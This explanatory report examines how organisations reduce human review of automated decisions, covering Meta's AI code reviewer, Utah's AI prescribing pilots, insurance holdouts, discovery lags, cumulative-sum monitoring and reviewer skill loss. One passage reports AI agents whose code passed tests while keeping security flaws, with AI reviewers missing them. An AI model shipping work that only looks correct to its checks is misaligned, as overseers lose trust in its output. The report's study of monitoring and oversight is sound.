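1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to financial reporting law, changes that need special reviews, and any source that Meta hasn't approved.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, a failure in a live service. By default only the safest 20% of changes qualify, but tools with a good record can use the safest 50%.
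3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It has to place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person.

A change that passes is merged after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. The default is stricter for changes written by people. Only the safest 5% qualify, and a person reviews most of these after the merge unless they also pass a further set of checks. For simple scripts that make the same mechanical edit every time, people approve the script once, and its changes skip the risk score and the AI reviewer.

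Meta also checks the record of each runbook, a set of standing instructions that tells an AI tool how to make a particular kind of change. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few changes undone or rejected by people, and merged a minimum number of changes. Meta caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 merged changes per day. It blocks runbooks that have caused incidents and can pause a whole category of automation after a safety problem.

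A 60-day record is a reasonable filter but weak proof of safety. A runbook with 1,000 merged changes and no incidents could still cause about one incident per 330 changes. The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage ran for more than three months before it did harm, so whatever introduced it would have kept a clean 60-day record. Once a runbook qualifies, people also see fewer of its changes, which makes the count of human rejections less useful.

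People undid RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. These ratios mostly can't show what happens when people stop reviewing, because RADAR picks the safest changes and leaves the dangerous ones to people. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would cause 40% of the incidents, so even if people reviewed everything, an unflagged change would be about 13 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one.

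Suppose that, with human review, low-risk changes cause one incident per 100,000 changes and all others cause 100. If Meta stops reviewing the low-risk changes and their rate doubles to two per 100,000, it is one fiftieth of the rate for the others. The published ratio could therefore have resulted from a policy that doubled incidents among the changes it affected, had no effect on them, or reduced them.

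Adams and colleagues calculate both rates out of the changes RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it didn't merge. If the counts of undone changes and incidents cover only the changes RADAR merged, dividing by those alone would raise the ratios to just over a half and about one in 31.

The evidence for loosening the filters is weaker still. Meta widened the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer. But they report the same two ratios only for all 535,000 changes combined, not separately for before and after the threshold was widened. If the newly admitted changes caused more trouble than the earlier ones, the combined ratios might not show it.

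The paper doesn't give exact dates or the minimum time Meta tracked each change. At its peak rate of about 25,000 changes a day, RADAR would review 535,000 in about three weeks. If volume grew quickly, many changes may have been only days or weeks old when Meta counted incidents, leaving little time for latent faults to surface. A fair comparison would track every change for the same number of days.

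Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They note that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, that the kinds of changes and the rules shifted during the rollout, and that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident. They also say their figures don't measure the marginal value of the reviews RADAR replaced. The most direct evidence about that value is in a footnote, where they seem to say that experts examined the incidents and thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and the experts judged them after the fact.

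Meta could settle the question with fairly little extra review. RADAR approves about 60% of eligible changes, so on a busy day it might approve 15,000. If Meta sent a random 5% of those to human reviewers, three months at that rate would give it about 67,000 reviewed changes that had passed the same filters as the unreviewed ones. Incidents might still be too rare to compare, but Meta could count undone changes and the serious faults that reviewers found.

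### Utah's prescription pilots

Nolla Health, a startup, began a one-year pilot in Utah on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Prescribing normally requires a medical licence, so the company needed an exemption. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants one for 12 months and specifies that the exemption isn't an endorsement.

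The Utah pilot starts with low-risk, mostly reversible work, since the AI system can prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For about the next 500 patients, physicians review each prescription after the AI system issues it. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, instead describes this second stage as covering the first 500 prescriptions. After the second stage, physicians review only a sample.

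The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that the first 100 patients are critically important. They are useful for finding common problems, such as a confusing form, but reveal very little about rare ones. If 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 600 with none it could be as high as 0.5%. At 0.5%, an app that issued one prescription to each of 50,000 patients would make 250 serious errors.

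Nolla Health also tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. That is enough to detect much rarer errors, provided the cases resembled those of real patients and someone reliable determined the correct answers.

The pilot moves to each new stage after a set number of patients rather than a set period. If 600 people signed up in the first few weeks, physicians would switch to reviewing only a sample of prescriptions before most patients had finished their treatment. Weekly check-ins with patients should reveal treatments that don't work or that irritate the skin, and Nolla Health sends the state monthly reports. But the pilot has no comparison group, so if 5% of patients report a bad reaction, the state can't tell whether physicians would have done better. The company could create a comparison group by having physicians continue to approve prescriptions in advance for a randomly chosen tenth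 of patients.

Utah's other prescribing pilot has moved more slowly. In January 2026, Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. It planned for doctors to approve every renewal at first, then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in the first phase after seven months. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but the AI policy office said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. Because a doctor was still authorising every renewal, the lack of incidents couldn't show much about what the AI system would do alone.

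In the first five months, Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI system recommended. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first didn't approve, which raised the share that at least one physician thought appropriate to 97%. The second review could only raise this share, because nobody gave a second opinion on the renewals that the first physician had approved. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, State of Utah officials said that clinicians agree with the AI system as often as they agree with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

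The physicians also thought that 31% of the AI system's refusals to renew were too cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could adjust the system to approve more. If it does, the 91% figure will have been measured on an earlier version of the system. The additional approvals are likely to be the more doubtful cases, so physicians should again check all of them before the pilot moves on.

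### How life insurers estimate deaths that haven't happened

Life insurers face a much longer delay. In 2012 some of them began to waive blood tests and medical examinations for applicants who seemed healthy, a practice called accelerated underwriting. The reinsurer Gen Re surveyed 30 American insurers in 2025 and found that an average of 59% of applications qualified. If the practice lets in people who are sicker than they seem, the extra deaths may take decades to show up. As late as July 2026, *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) described reliable claims data as still emerging.

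Insurers therefore estimate the extra deaths from two kinds of check. One is a random holdout, in which the insurer randomly selects some applicants who qualify for the short route and has them take the full tests anyway. The other is a later audit, in which the insurer obtains the medical records of customers it has already accepted. In both, the insurer compares the price category the customer got with the one that fuller evidence supports.

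Suppose an insurer holds out 1,000 applicants whom the short route would have accepted as ordinary risks. The tests confirm this for 980 but reveal that 20 are so ill that the insurer would have refused them. If people in that condition die at five times the ordinary rate, expected deaths are

(980 × 1 + 20 × 5) / 1,000 = 1.08

times what the insurer planned for, an increase of 8%. Only 2% of the applicants account for all of it. PartnerRe (2024), another company that insures insurers, found the same pattern in real audits, where rare but severe cases contributed most to the estimated extra deaths. That makes small samples unreliable. Chance alone could easily have produced 12 such applicants instead of 20, and an estimate of 5%.

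In *Accelerated Underwriting*, Seeman and Herzog (2024) collected audits of more than 33,000 people from 30 programmes. In 81% of cases, the fuller evidence led to the same price category. They estimate extra deaths at 12% using random holdouts and 15% using later audits, and these estimates have tended to rise over the years. The two methods also detect different things, because blood tests can reveal smoking that someone denied and a doctor may not know about, while medical records show past illnesses that a blood test can't reveal.

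Holdouts are also biased because some applicants withdraw when the insurer asks for tests. Seeman and Herzog cite a 2022 survey in which an average of 10% of applicants withdrew. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants in the example withdrew, and ten of those were seriously ill, the estimate would fall from 8% to about 4%. People may also answer health questions more honestly if they know a test is possible. A health insurer could have a similar problem if its reviewers ask for more documents and some claimants give up. It should count those claims in the holdout and find out what happened to them.

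The estimate also depends on assumptions that no audit can check until people die. In the example, a death rate three times the ordinary one would give an increase of 4%, and ten times would give 18%. Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, discuss a subtler assumption about how ill any people are whom the new method rejects but the old tests would have accepted. If they are ordinary risks, rejecting them doesn't reduce the death rate. If they are as ill as the people the old tests rejected, the new method has found something the tests missed, and this could cancel out the whole increase. Hu and Pickett publish the estimates under both assumptions as a range, which is more honest than a single figure.

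A percentage may not show where the harm falls. Hu and Kocisak give the example of a 35-year-old man with a $250,000 policy whom the short route puts in too cheap a category, at an expected cost of $69. The same percentage error would cost far more for an older customer with a larger policy. They recommend that an insurer whose only aim is to cut costs compare the added cost of deaths with the money it saves on tests. The health insurer can likewise compare its reviewers' salaries with the cost of extra errors, but it has to count the harm to claimants as well as its own losses.

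### Keeping a random holdout after the trial

The AI system, the policies and the claimants will all change after the trial, so the insurer should keep reviewing a random share of claims indefinitely. Munich Re's *Random holdouts*, a guide for life insurers, advises drawing the sample after every other rule has run, and only from cases that would otherwise go through automatically. A sample drawn earlier would include cases that people would review anyway. The guide also warns against treating the sample as protection. If the insurer reviews 5% of claims, the other 95% benefit only if somebody uses the results to correct the system.

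Holdouts of about 5% are common in life insurance, though Society of Actuaries (2019) figures range from 0.5% to 11%. Munich Re recommends several hundred to 1,000 cases a year, but that is enough only because fuller evidence changes the category in about a fifth of cases. At the health insurer, 1,000 claims would contain only about ten faults.

A 5% holdout from the small payments would contain 2,500 claims a month, of which 25 would be faulty, and reviewers would catch about 15. This count is available as soon as the reviewers finish, unlike a comparison of harmful escapes. It could vary by chance between about 8 and 25. If the AI system's fault rate doubled, the reviewers would catch about 30, and the insurer would probably notice within a month. If the rate rose by only a fifth, the count would rise to 18, and the insurer would need more than a year of holdouts to distinguish that increase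 from chance.

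## Deciding how long to wait and what to monitor

The sample sizes for the staged trial assume that the insurer finds every harmful escape, but finding them all takes months or years. The insurer therefore has to decide how old a group of claims must be before it judges the results, and what to monitor in the meantime.

### Comparing claims of the same age

A discovery-lag curve gives the share of harmful escapes that people have recognised by a given time after the decision. Suppose people recognise half of the insurer's escapes within six months, and that an undiscovered error is equally likely to surface in any month, however old it is. The curve is then exponential, and the share known after t months is

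F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/6)

A cohort is all the claims decided in the same period, followed over time. One month after the reviewers leave, about 55 of the new cohort's 500 harmful escapes are known. A manager compares this with a cohort from two years earlier, when reviewers still read every claim, and finds that about 188 of that cohort's 200 harmful escapes are known. Harmful escapes seem to have fallen by 71%, but they have risen to 2.5 times their old level.

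| Age of the claims | Share discovered | Known errors with review (200 in total) | Known errors without review (500 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 22 | 55 |
| 3 months | 29% | 59 | 146 |
| 6 months | 50% | 100 | 250 |
| 12 months | 75% | 150 | 375 |
| 24 months | 94% | 188 | 469 |

The manager should have compared 55 with 22, the number known when the older cohort was one month old. The ratio is 2.5, as in every other row. With counts this small, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.1. If the insurer averages the one-month counts of twelve old cohorts, the range narrows to between 1.9 and 3.3.

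The manager has to measure each claim's age from that claim's own date. If the manager counted errors on the last day of the month, many claims would be only days old, and the manager would know of about 28 errors instead of 55.

A monthly total of newly discovered errors is also misleading, because most of the errors come from old claims. If 200 errors have escaped every month for several years, the insurer discovers about 200 a month. It would discover about 217 in the first month without reviewers, an increase of 8%, and about 341 in the sixth.

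### Estimating the curve from older cohorts

To estimate its own curve, the insurer records when it made each wrong decision in its old cohorts and when someone recognised the error. In the two-year-old cohort, it would find about 150 errors recognised in the first year and 38 in the second. If each later year brings a quarter as many as the year before, about 12 are still to be recognised, for a total of 200.

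This total leaves out errors that nobody will ever discover, such as overpayments that claimants don't report. Comparing cohorts at the same age still gives the right ratio if the share of errors that are never discovered is the same before and after human review is removed.

Younger cohorts are also informative, but only about the early part of the curve. Survival analysis is the usual way to include them. Medical researchers developed it for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) applies one such method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, to the lifetimes of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities. The estimator divides time into short intervals and, in each one, uses only the cases that researchers could still observe.

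Suppose the insurer has three reviewed cohorts of 100,000 claims, aged three, six and twelve months. All three cover the first three months, in which people discover errors in 176 of 300,000 claims. Two cover the next three months, with 83 errors in about 200,000 claims. Only the oldest covers the last six months, with 50 errors in about 100,000 claims. The shares of claims with no error discovered in each period are 99.941%, 99.959% and 99.950%. Multiplying these shares gives 99.85%, so people discover an error in 0.15% of claims within a year, or 150 per 100,000.

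The calculation follows claims rather than errors because the insurer doesn't know how many undiscovered errors it has. It also assumes that when the insurer loses track of claims, the reasons are unrelated to errors. If customers leave because the insurer wrongly refused their claims, the estimate will be too low.

A simpler solution is to follow every case for the same length of time. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, measures how soon attackers exploit newly published flaws. In one comparison, it counts only attacks listed within 90 days of a flaw's publication. Its 2026 figures include only flaws published by mid-July, so that attacks on the newest ones had time to be listed.

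### How long software faults stay hidden

Software provides the best data on how long flaws go undiscovered, because developers keep a dated record of every change. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the time between the change that introduced a security flaw and the change that fixed it, for more than 5,000 flaws in 11 open-source projects. The mean was 1,501 days and the median was 1,078 days, about three years. Project means ranged from about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to almost nine years for the network tool Tcpdump. An exponential curve fitted 98% of the data well.

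If the median time to discovery were three years, people would find only about 2% of flaws within a month. After a month, the insurer would know of about ten of its 500 harmful escapes, rather than 55. A 60-day record, like the one Meta requires for its automatic approvals, would reveal about 4% of the flaws.

Ordinary bugs surface faster. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) analysed about 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found a median lifetime of 0.7 years and a mean of 2.1. The lifetimes don't follow an exponential curve. An exponential with that median would leave fewer than 1% of bugs undiscovered after five years, but 13.5% of the known bugs lasted at least that long. An insurer that fitted an exponential to its first few months of discoveries could therefore badly underestimate how many errors remained.

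One of the oldest bugs, a memory leak, lasted 19 years. To reproduce it, a developer had to run a particular stress test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

Qu's figures also show how incomplete follow-up makes recent work look better than it is. Known bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those introduced in 2022 lasted 0.8 years, but the 2022 average cannot yet include bugs that take ten years to find. Qu therefore prefers to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%.

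Even that comparison is too favourable, because the 69% is a share of the bugs found so far. If developers eventually find another 5,000 bugs from 2022, that share will fall to 48%. The 0% for 2010 is hard to believe and probably reflects poor records, since the analysis relies on a tag that only 28% of fixes carry. The insurer can avoid a growing denominator by dividing by the number of claims decided, which doesn't change as people discover more errors.

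These lags all come from faults that someone eventually found and fixed. They may also be longer than the time it took for someone to first learn of the fault. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that attackers, brokers and government contractors have searched the same software for decades, so a flaw that looks newly discovered may have been privately known for years.

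### Lags in agent-written software

Researchers have good evidence that faults in software written by AI agents can get past the usual tests, but very little evidence on how long those faults stay hidden. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems. Among 1,030 usable results, they confirmed 170 silent failures, meaning code that passed the available tests but had a security flaw. In one example, an agent had to stop a program from running commands hidden in a user's input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

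In 48% of the silent failures, the agent had left out a protection the task needed. In 31% it had introduced a new flaw, and in 21% its defence was too weak. Several systems included an AI reviewer, but none of these reviewers stopped any of the confirmed failures that reached them. The 170 failures are 17% of the results, but this is a poor estimate of the rate in current software because Bai and colleagues chose tasks partly to find more failures of interest, and every system ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

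The experiment can't show how long the flaws would have lasted, because nobody used the code. A related analysis, *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), suggests that measuring this will also require knowing when each fault began. Of 95 silent failures in agents' repairs, 73 came from flaws already in the file and only 19 from the agent's own code. A company that dated all 95 from the agent's change would underestimate the age of the existing flaws and wrongly blame the agent for them.

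The incidents Wu reported in a running system of agents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had been running for only about three months when the study ended, so Wu could hardly have observed a longer delay, and the data exclude any failures that were still undetected.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with a similar limit. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, and by April 2026 they had. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

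That may not show that the company lost little by reviewing less, because He and colleagues counted each revert in the month someone made it and didn't trace it to the change it undid. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and undoes 2% of them three months later. If it doubles its output within those three months, its 20 reverts will be only 1% of that month's 2,000 changes. The revert share will have halved even though the newer changes are as bad as the old ones, because their reverts haven't happened yet. Total output at the company in the study roughly tripled.

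He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the first 7 or 14 days after AI-written changes. They did, but they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two increases was negligible. On the insurer's curve, people would discover only about 5% of errors within 14 days, and on the curve for security flaws, less than 1%.

The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues conclude no more than that. They call their measures "short-horizon proxies" and say they can't rule out harm to quality. To learn more, the company could trace each revert and bug fix to the change that made it necessary, then compare changes made before and after the switch when each is six and twelve months old.

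### When losing the reviewers slows discovery

Even comparing decisions at the same age can mislead if errors take longer to discover after the reviewers leave. For example, a reviewer who opens a customer's file to check a new claim may notice that the insurer wrongly refused an earlier one, and those discoveries stop when nobody reads the files.

If reviewers had made half of all discoveries, removing them would double the median lag to 12 months, and only 28 of the new cohort's 500 escapes would be known after a month. An insurer that compared this with the old cohort's 22 would conclude that harm had risen by about a quarter, when it had risen by 150%.

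To check for this, the insurer might randomly choose 10,000 unreviewed claims, wait until they are six months old, and have examiners decide each one again without knowing whether anyone has complained. If the examiners miss none, they should find about 50 harmful errors. On the old curve, about 25 of those would already be known, though the number could range from about 18 to 32 by chance. If the median lag had doubled, only about 15 would be known.

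The insurer waits because if examiners found and corrected the errors in the first week, it would learn how many there were but not how long they would have stayed hidden. It should still audit for wrongly refused operations immediately, even though it will learn less about the lag. The delayed audit also finds errors that would never have surfaced on their own, which a curve based on complaints can't include.

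Automated searches can also speed up discovery. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single automated run had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could let an ordinary user take control of a computer. Those flaws would have surfaced much more slowly without the search, so past delays are a poor guide to how soon such flaws will surface now.

AI also changes which faults people hear about. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source projects, reports that AI found 52% of the bugs it discovered by reading the source code. In reports that didn't involve AI, people found only 6% of bugs that way and 66% through normal use of the software. A sudden rise in known faults may therefore mean that someone has started searching for them, so the insurer should record how people found each error as well as when.

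### Choosing how long to wait

A trial can give an answer sooner if it includes more claims. Distinguishing an escape rate of 0.5% from one of 0.2% takes about 6,100 claims per group when every error is known. After one month, the rates of known errors are only about 0.055% and 0.022%, so the insurer needs about 56,000 claims per group.

| Age at which the insurer compares the groups | Claims per group | Extra harmful errors in the trial if the true rate without review is 0.5% |
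|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 56,000 | 168 |
| 3 months | 20,800 | 62 |
| 6 months | 12,200 | 37 |
| 12 months | 8,100 | 24 |
| 24 months | 6,500 | 20 |

To get an answer sooner, the insurer has to expose more claimants to unreviewed decisions. Waiting six months instead of one reduces the extra harm by more than three-quarters, but a second year avoids only about four more errors. With this curve, six to twelve months seems a reasonable wait between the larger stages. The figures assume the insurer sends all other claims to reviewers during the wait.

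For some actions, even a month is too long to wait. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring that can stop an agent while it acts, especially when the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, or the agent has a persistent memory and can choose its own tools. It gives sending money as an example of an irreversible action. The insurer could hold large payments for a day while further checks run, though this wouldn't catch errors that look correct in the file.

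### Cumulative-sum monitoring

After the trial, the insurer needs to notice if errors become more common again. A monthly limit works well for detecting large jumps, but a small, lasting increase may never exceed it. A cumulative sum adds up small excesses until their total is too large to attribute to chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes this method as a way to detect small but persistent changes in medical AI systems.

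Suppose the insurer wants to keep harm at its old level of 200 escapes a month. Each working day, it looks at the claims it decided exactly one month earlier and counts the known harmful errors. There should be about 22 a month, or one a day. If harm rose to 500 escapes a month, there would be about 2.5 a day. The insurer chooses an allowance between these values, say two, and keeps a running total:

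1. Start the total at zero.
2. Each day, add the number of known errors and subtract two.
3. If the result is negative, set it to zero, so that a long run of good days can't hide a later rise.
4. Sound an alarm if the total reaches a level chosen in advance, such as four.

In symbols, with X for the day's count and k for the allowance, the new total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k)

If the counts on five days are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 3, the total goes 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, and the alarm sounds on the fifth day. No single day's count would have stood out much. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which uses this method to monitor groups of AI agents, resets the total to zero after each alarm. The insurer should also decide beforehand which alarms are tripwires, meaning results that pause the removal or bring review back.

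A low alarm level detects a rise sooner but causes more false alarms. The table gives the average times if each day's count varies only by chance.

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Delay if errors rise by half | Delay if errors rise to 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 months | 26 working days | 5 working days |
| 4 | 2 years | 51 working days | 7 working days |
| 5 | 7 years | 97 working days | 9 working days |

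All these delays add to the month that the claims need to age. With an alarm level of four, the method does better than a simple rule that sounds an alarm on any day with five or more known errors. That rule would cause about one false alarm a year and take nine working days to detect a rise to 2.5 times the usual error rate. If detecting a 50% rise matters most, the insurer should use an allowance closer to 1.2 and a higher alarm level.

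The same trade-off appears in tests on AI systems. *KAISEN* (2026) used cumulative sums to monitor models that predict 16 diseases. When the researchers doubled the alarm level, runs with a false alarm fell from 11 to 3 out of 48, while runs in which the monitor detected a planted change fell only from 41 to 38. The trade-off was steeper in *CURA* (2026), which monitors AI agents as they operate a computer. Its strictest setting caught 28% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 2.4% of successful ones. A looser setting caught 61% but wrongly stopped 15.9%.

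A cumulative sum of known errors is reliable only if the lag curve it uses is accurate. If the median lag doubled when the reviewers left, a rise to 500 escapes a month would produce about 1.3 known errors a day, and the alarm would take more than five months on average instead of seven working days. The insurer should keep a second cumulative sum for the faults that reviewers find in the random holdout, because those counts don't depend on complaints.

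### Early warning signs

Complaints usually arrive before anyone has confirmed an error, but most come from people who lost money, so an insurer that watched only complaints could miss a large rise in overpayments. Complaints may also increase because customers have learned that an AI system decides their claims. The insurer should therefore investigate a random sample of complaints and track the share that prove justified.

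Surveys of incidents are less useful. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a poll of 300 engineering leaders, 81% of whom said their organisation had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The poll's sponsor, Undo, sells debugging tools. A company that had one incident in 50,000 changes would answer the same way as a company that had 500 incidents in the same number of changes, and the figure is not compared with one for incidents linked to code that people wrote.

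Undo recommends tracking defect rates and the time to resolve problems. Time to resolution normally starts when someone notices a problem, so it leaves out the time before anyone noticed it. In Wu's system, noticing a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

Reversals, such as successful appeals or undone code changes, are stronger evidence of failure than complaints because someone has looked into the case, but they take longer to appear. A fall in reversals can be a bad sign if it happens because fewer people appeal or the appeals staff have a backlog.

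The insurer can count near misses, the faults that a later check stops, on the day they happen. In the running example, their normal level rises from 200 a month to 500 when the reviewers leave, so the insurer has to compare later counts with 500. A rise to 600 would suggest that the AI system has got worse. A fall to 400 could mean that the system has improved or that the check has weakened, and the insurer could plant a few faults to help tell which.

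Repeated repairs suggest that people are correcting symptoms without understanding the cause. In one of Qu's examples, a Linux developer noticed in 2024 that a program didn't properly check the lengths of some data fields. The developer couldn't make it crash but added a check anyway, and a year later a security researcher found a way around the check. In Wu's system, two days after a missing line was restored in one script, the same line was found to be missing from eight others, because an automated tool had made the same mistake in each. The insurer could count how many corrected claims need correcting again within six months, and how many policy rules staff have amended more than once.

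The insurer can test any of these signs on 24 past monthly cohorts that are all at least a year old. For each cohort, it would compare the sign in the first month after the decisions with the number of harmful errors known after a year. If cohorts with many early complaints don't have more errors, complaints deserve little weight. However, 24 cohorts with similar error rates can't show how a sign will change when the rate more than doubles, so the insurer will have to repeat the comparison once the first unreviewed cohorts are a year old.

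## Keeping the ability to restore human review

By the time monitoring shows that removing review was a mistake, many wrong decisions will already have taken effect. Suppose the insurer in the running example removes review from all 100,000 monthly claims and waits six months before acting on the results. By then, about 3,000 harmful escapes will have taken effect, compared with 1,200 if the reviewers had stayed. If the median discovery lag is six months, people will have recognised only about 840 of the 3,000. The insurer has to find the other 2,160 as well as prevent new ones, and the reviewers who could do this may have left or be out of practice.

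The risk of removing review therefore depends on how quickly the insurer could bring it back. At 300 extra escapes a month, restoring review within a week of an alarm limits further escapes to about 70. If the insurer needs six months to hire and train reviewers, it will have another 1,800 escapes.

### How better automation can weaken the fallback

Reviewers can lose their skill even if they keep their jobs, because a good automated checker leaves them less to do. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation where people and an automated checker look for errors together. The model works as follows:

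1. Evidence about each item comes from three sources: what anyone would notice without special training, the reviewers' skill, and the checker. The amounts add up, and more evidence means the organisation detects more errors.
2. Reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period. Practice and training replace it, but they cost money.
3. The organisation knows that the checker will be out of action 20% of the time. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including the harm from errors it misses.
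4. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled reviewers to catch, so the organisation pays for less practice and training.

If E is the total evidence, the share of errors detected is

Φ(√E − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the organisation wrongly flags, at 5%.

Gan and Gan calculate what happens with three checkers of different quality when each fails after a long period of working normally.

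| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Evidence from reviewers' skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
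| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

Evidence available without special training adds 0.25 to E in every column. The best checker adds 16, which brings E to 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73. If that checker fails, E drops to 0.73 and the reviewers detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that untrained people would detect.

These results come from a model, and Gan and Gan chose its parameters for illustration instead of estimating them from a real organisation. For the recovery figures, they also assume that retraining starts at once and helps from the next period. An insurer that had dismissed its reviewers would first have to hire new ones.

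The organisation in the model bears the full cost of every missed error, so it isn't being careless. Over the long run, including periods when the checker fails, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest, so buying the best one is sensible. But during failures it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest. If the organisation can't accept such a poor fallback, it has to set a minimum standard for its reviewers. Requiring them to be able to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails adds about 15% to its costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two.

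An organisation can also compensate for lost skill by flagging more items. If it raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, detection at the start of the best checker's failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. The insurer would then hold up about 20,000 sound claims a month instead of 5,000, which might be tolerable for a few weeks.

### How many reviewers to keep in reserve

New training takes time to help, and until then the organisation depends on the skill it already has. Gan and Gan give an example in which an organisation needs a capability of 1, loses 10% of its capability each period, and has to wait four periods before new training contributes. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To have enough in all four periods, it has to start with

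1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

More generally, the organisation needs a starting capability of K / q^(L − 1), where K is the required capability, q is the share that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training helps. With a delay of eight periods instead of four, it would need 2.09. People already in training reduce the starting capability needed. If they add 0.1 each period, 1 is enough.

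The same arithmetic gives the number of reviewers to keep in reserve. Suppose one reviewer can handle 1,000 claims a month, so that reviewing every claim takes 100 people. The insurer decides it needs at least 25 in an emergency, and training replacements takes four months. If a tenth of the reserve leaves or becomes unfit to review each month, the insurer needs 25 × 1.372, or about 35 reviewers, on the day the emergency begins.

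This calculation depends on how quickly the insurer's reserve reviewers lose skill, which the insurer can measure by giving them an unaided test every few months. A test with 100 faulty claims is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, so detecting a small decline will take several tests.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths, and the doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system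 was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Because the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, other changes could explain the fall. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

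The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the system arrived, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. This could mean the doctors had lost skill and the AI system only partly made up for it. A heavier workload or patients with fewer growths could also have lowered both figures.

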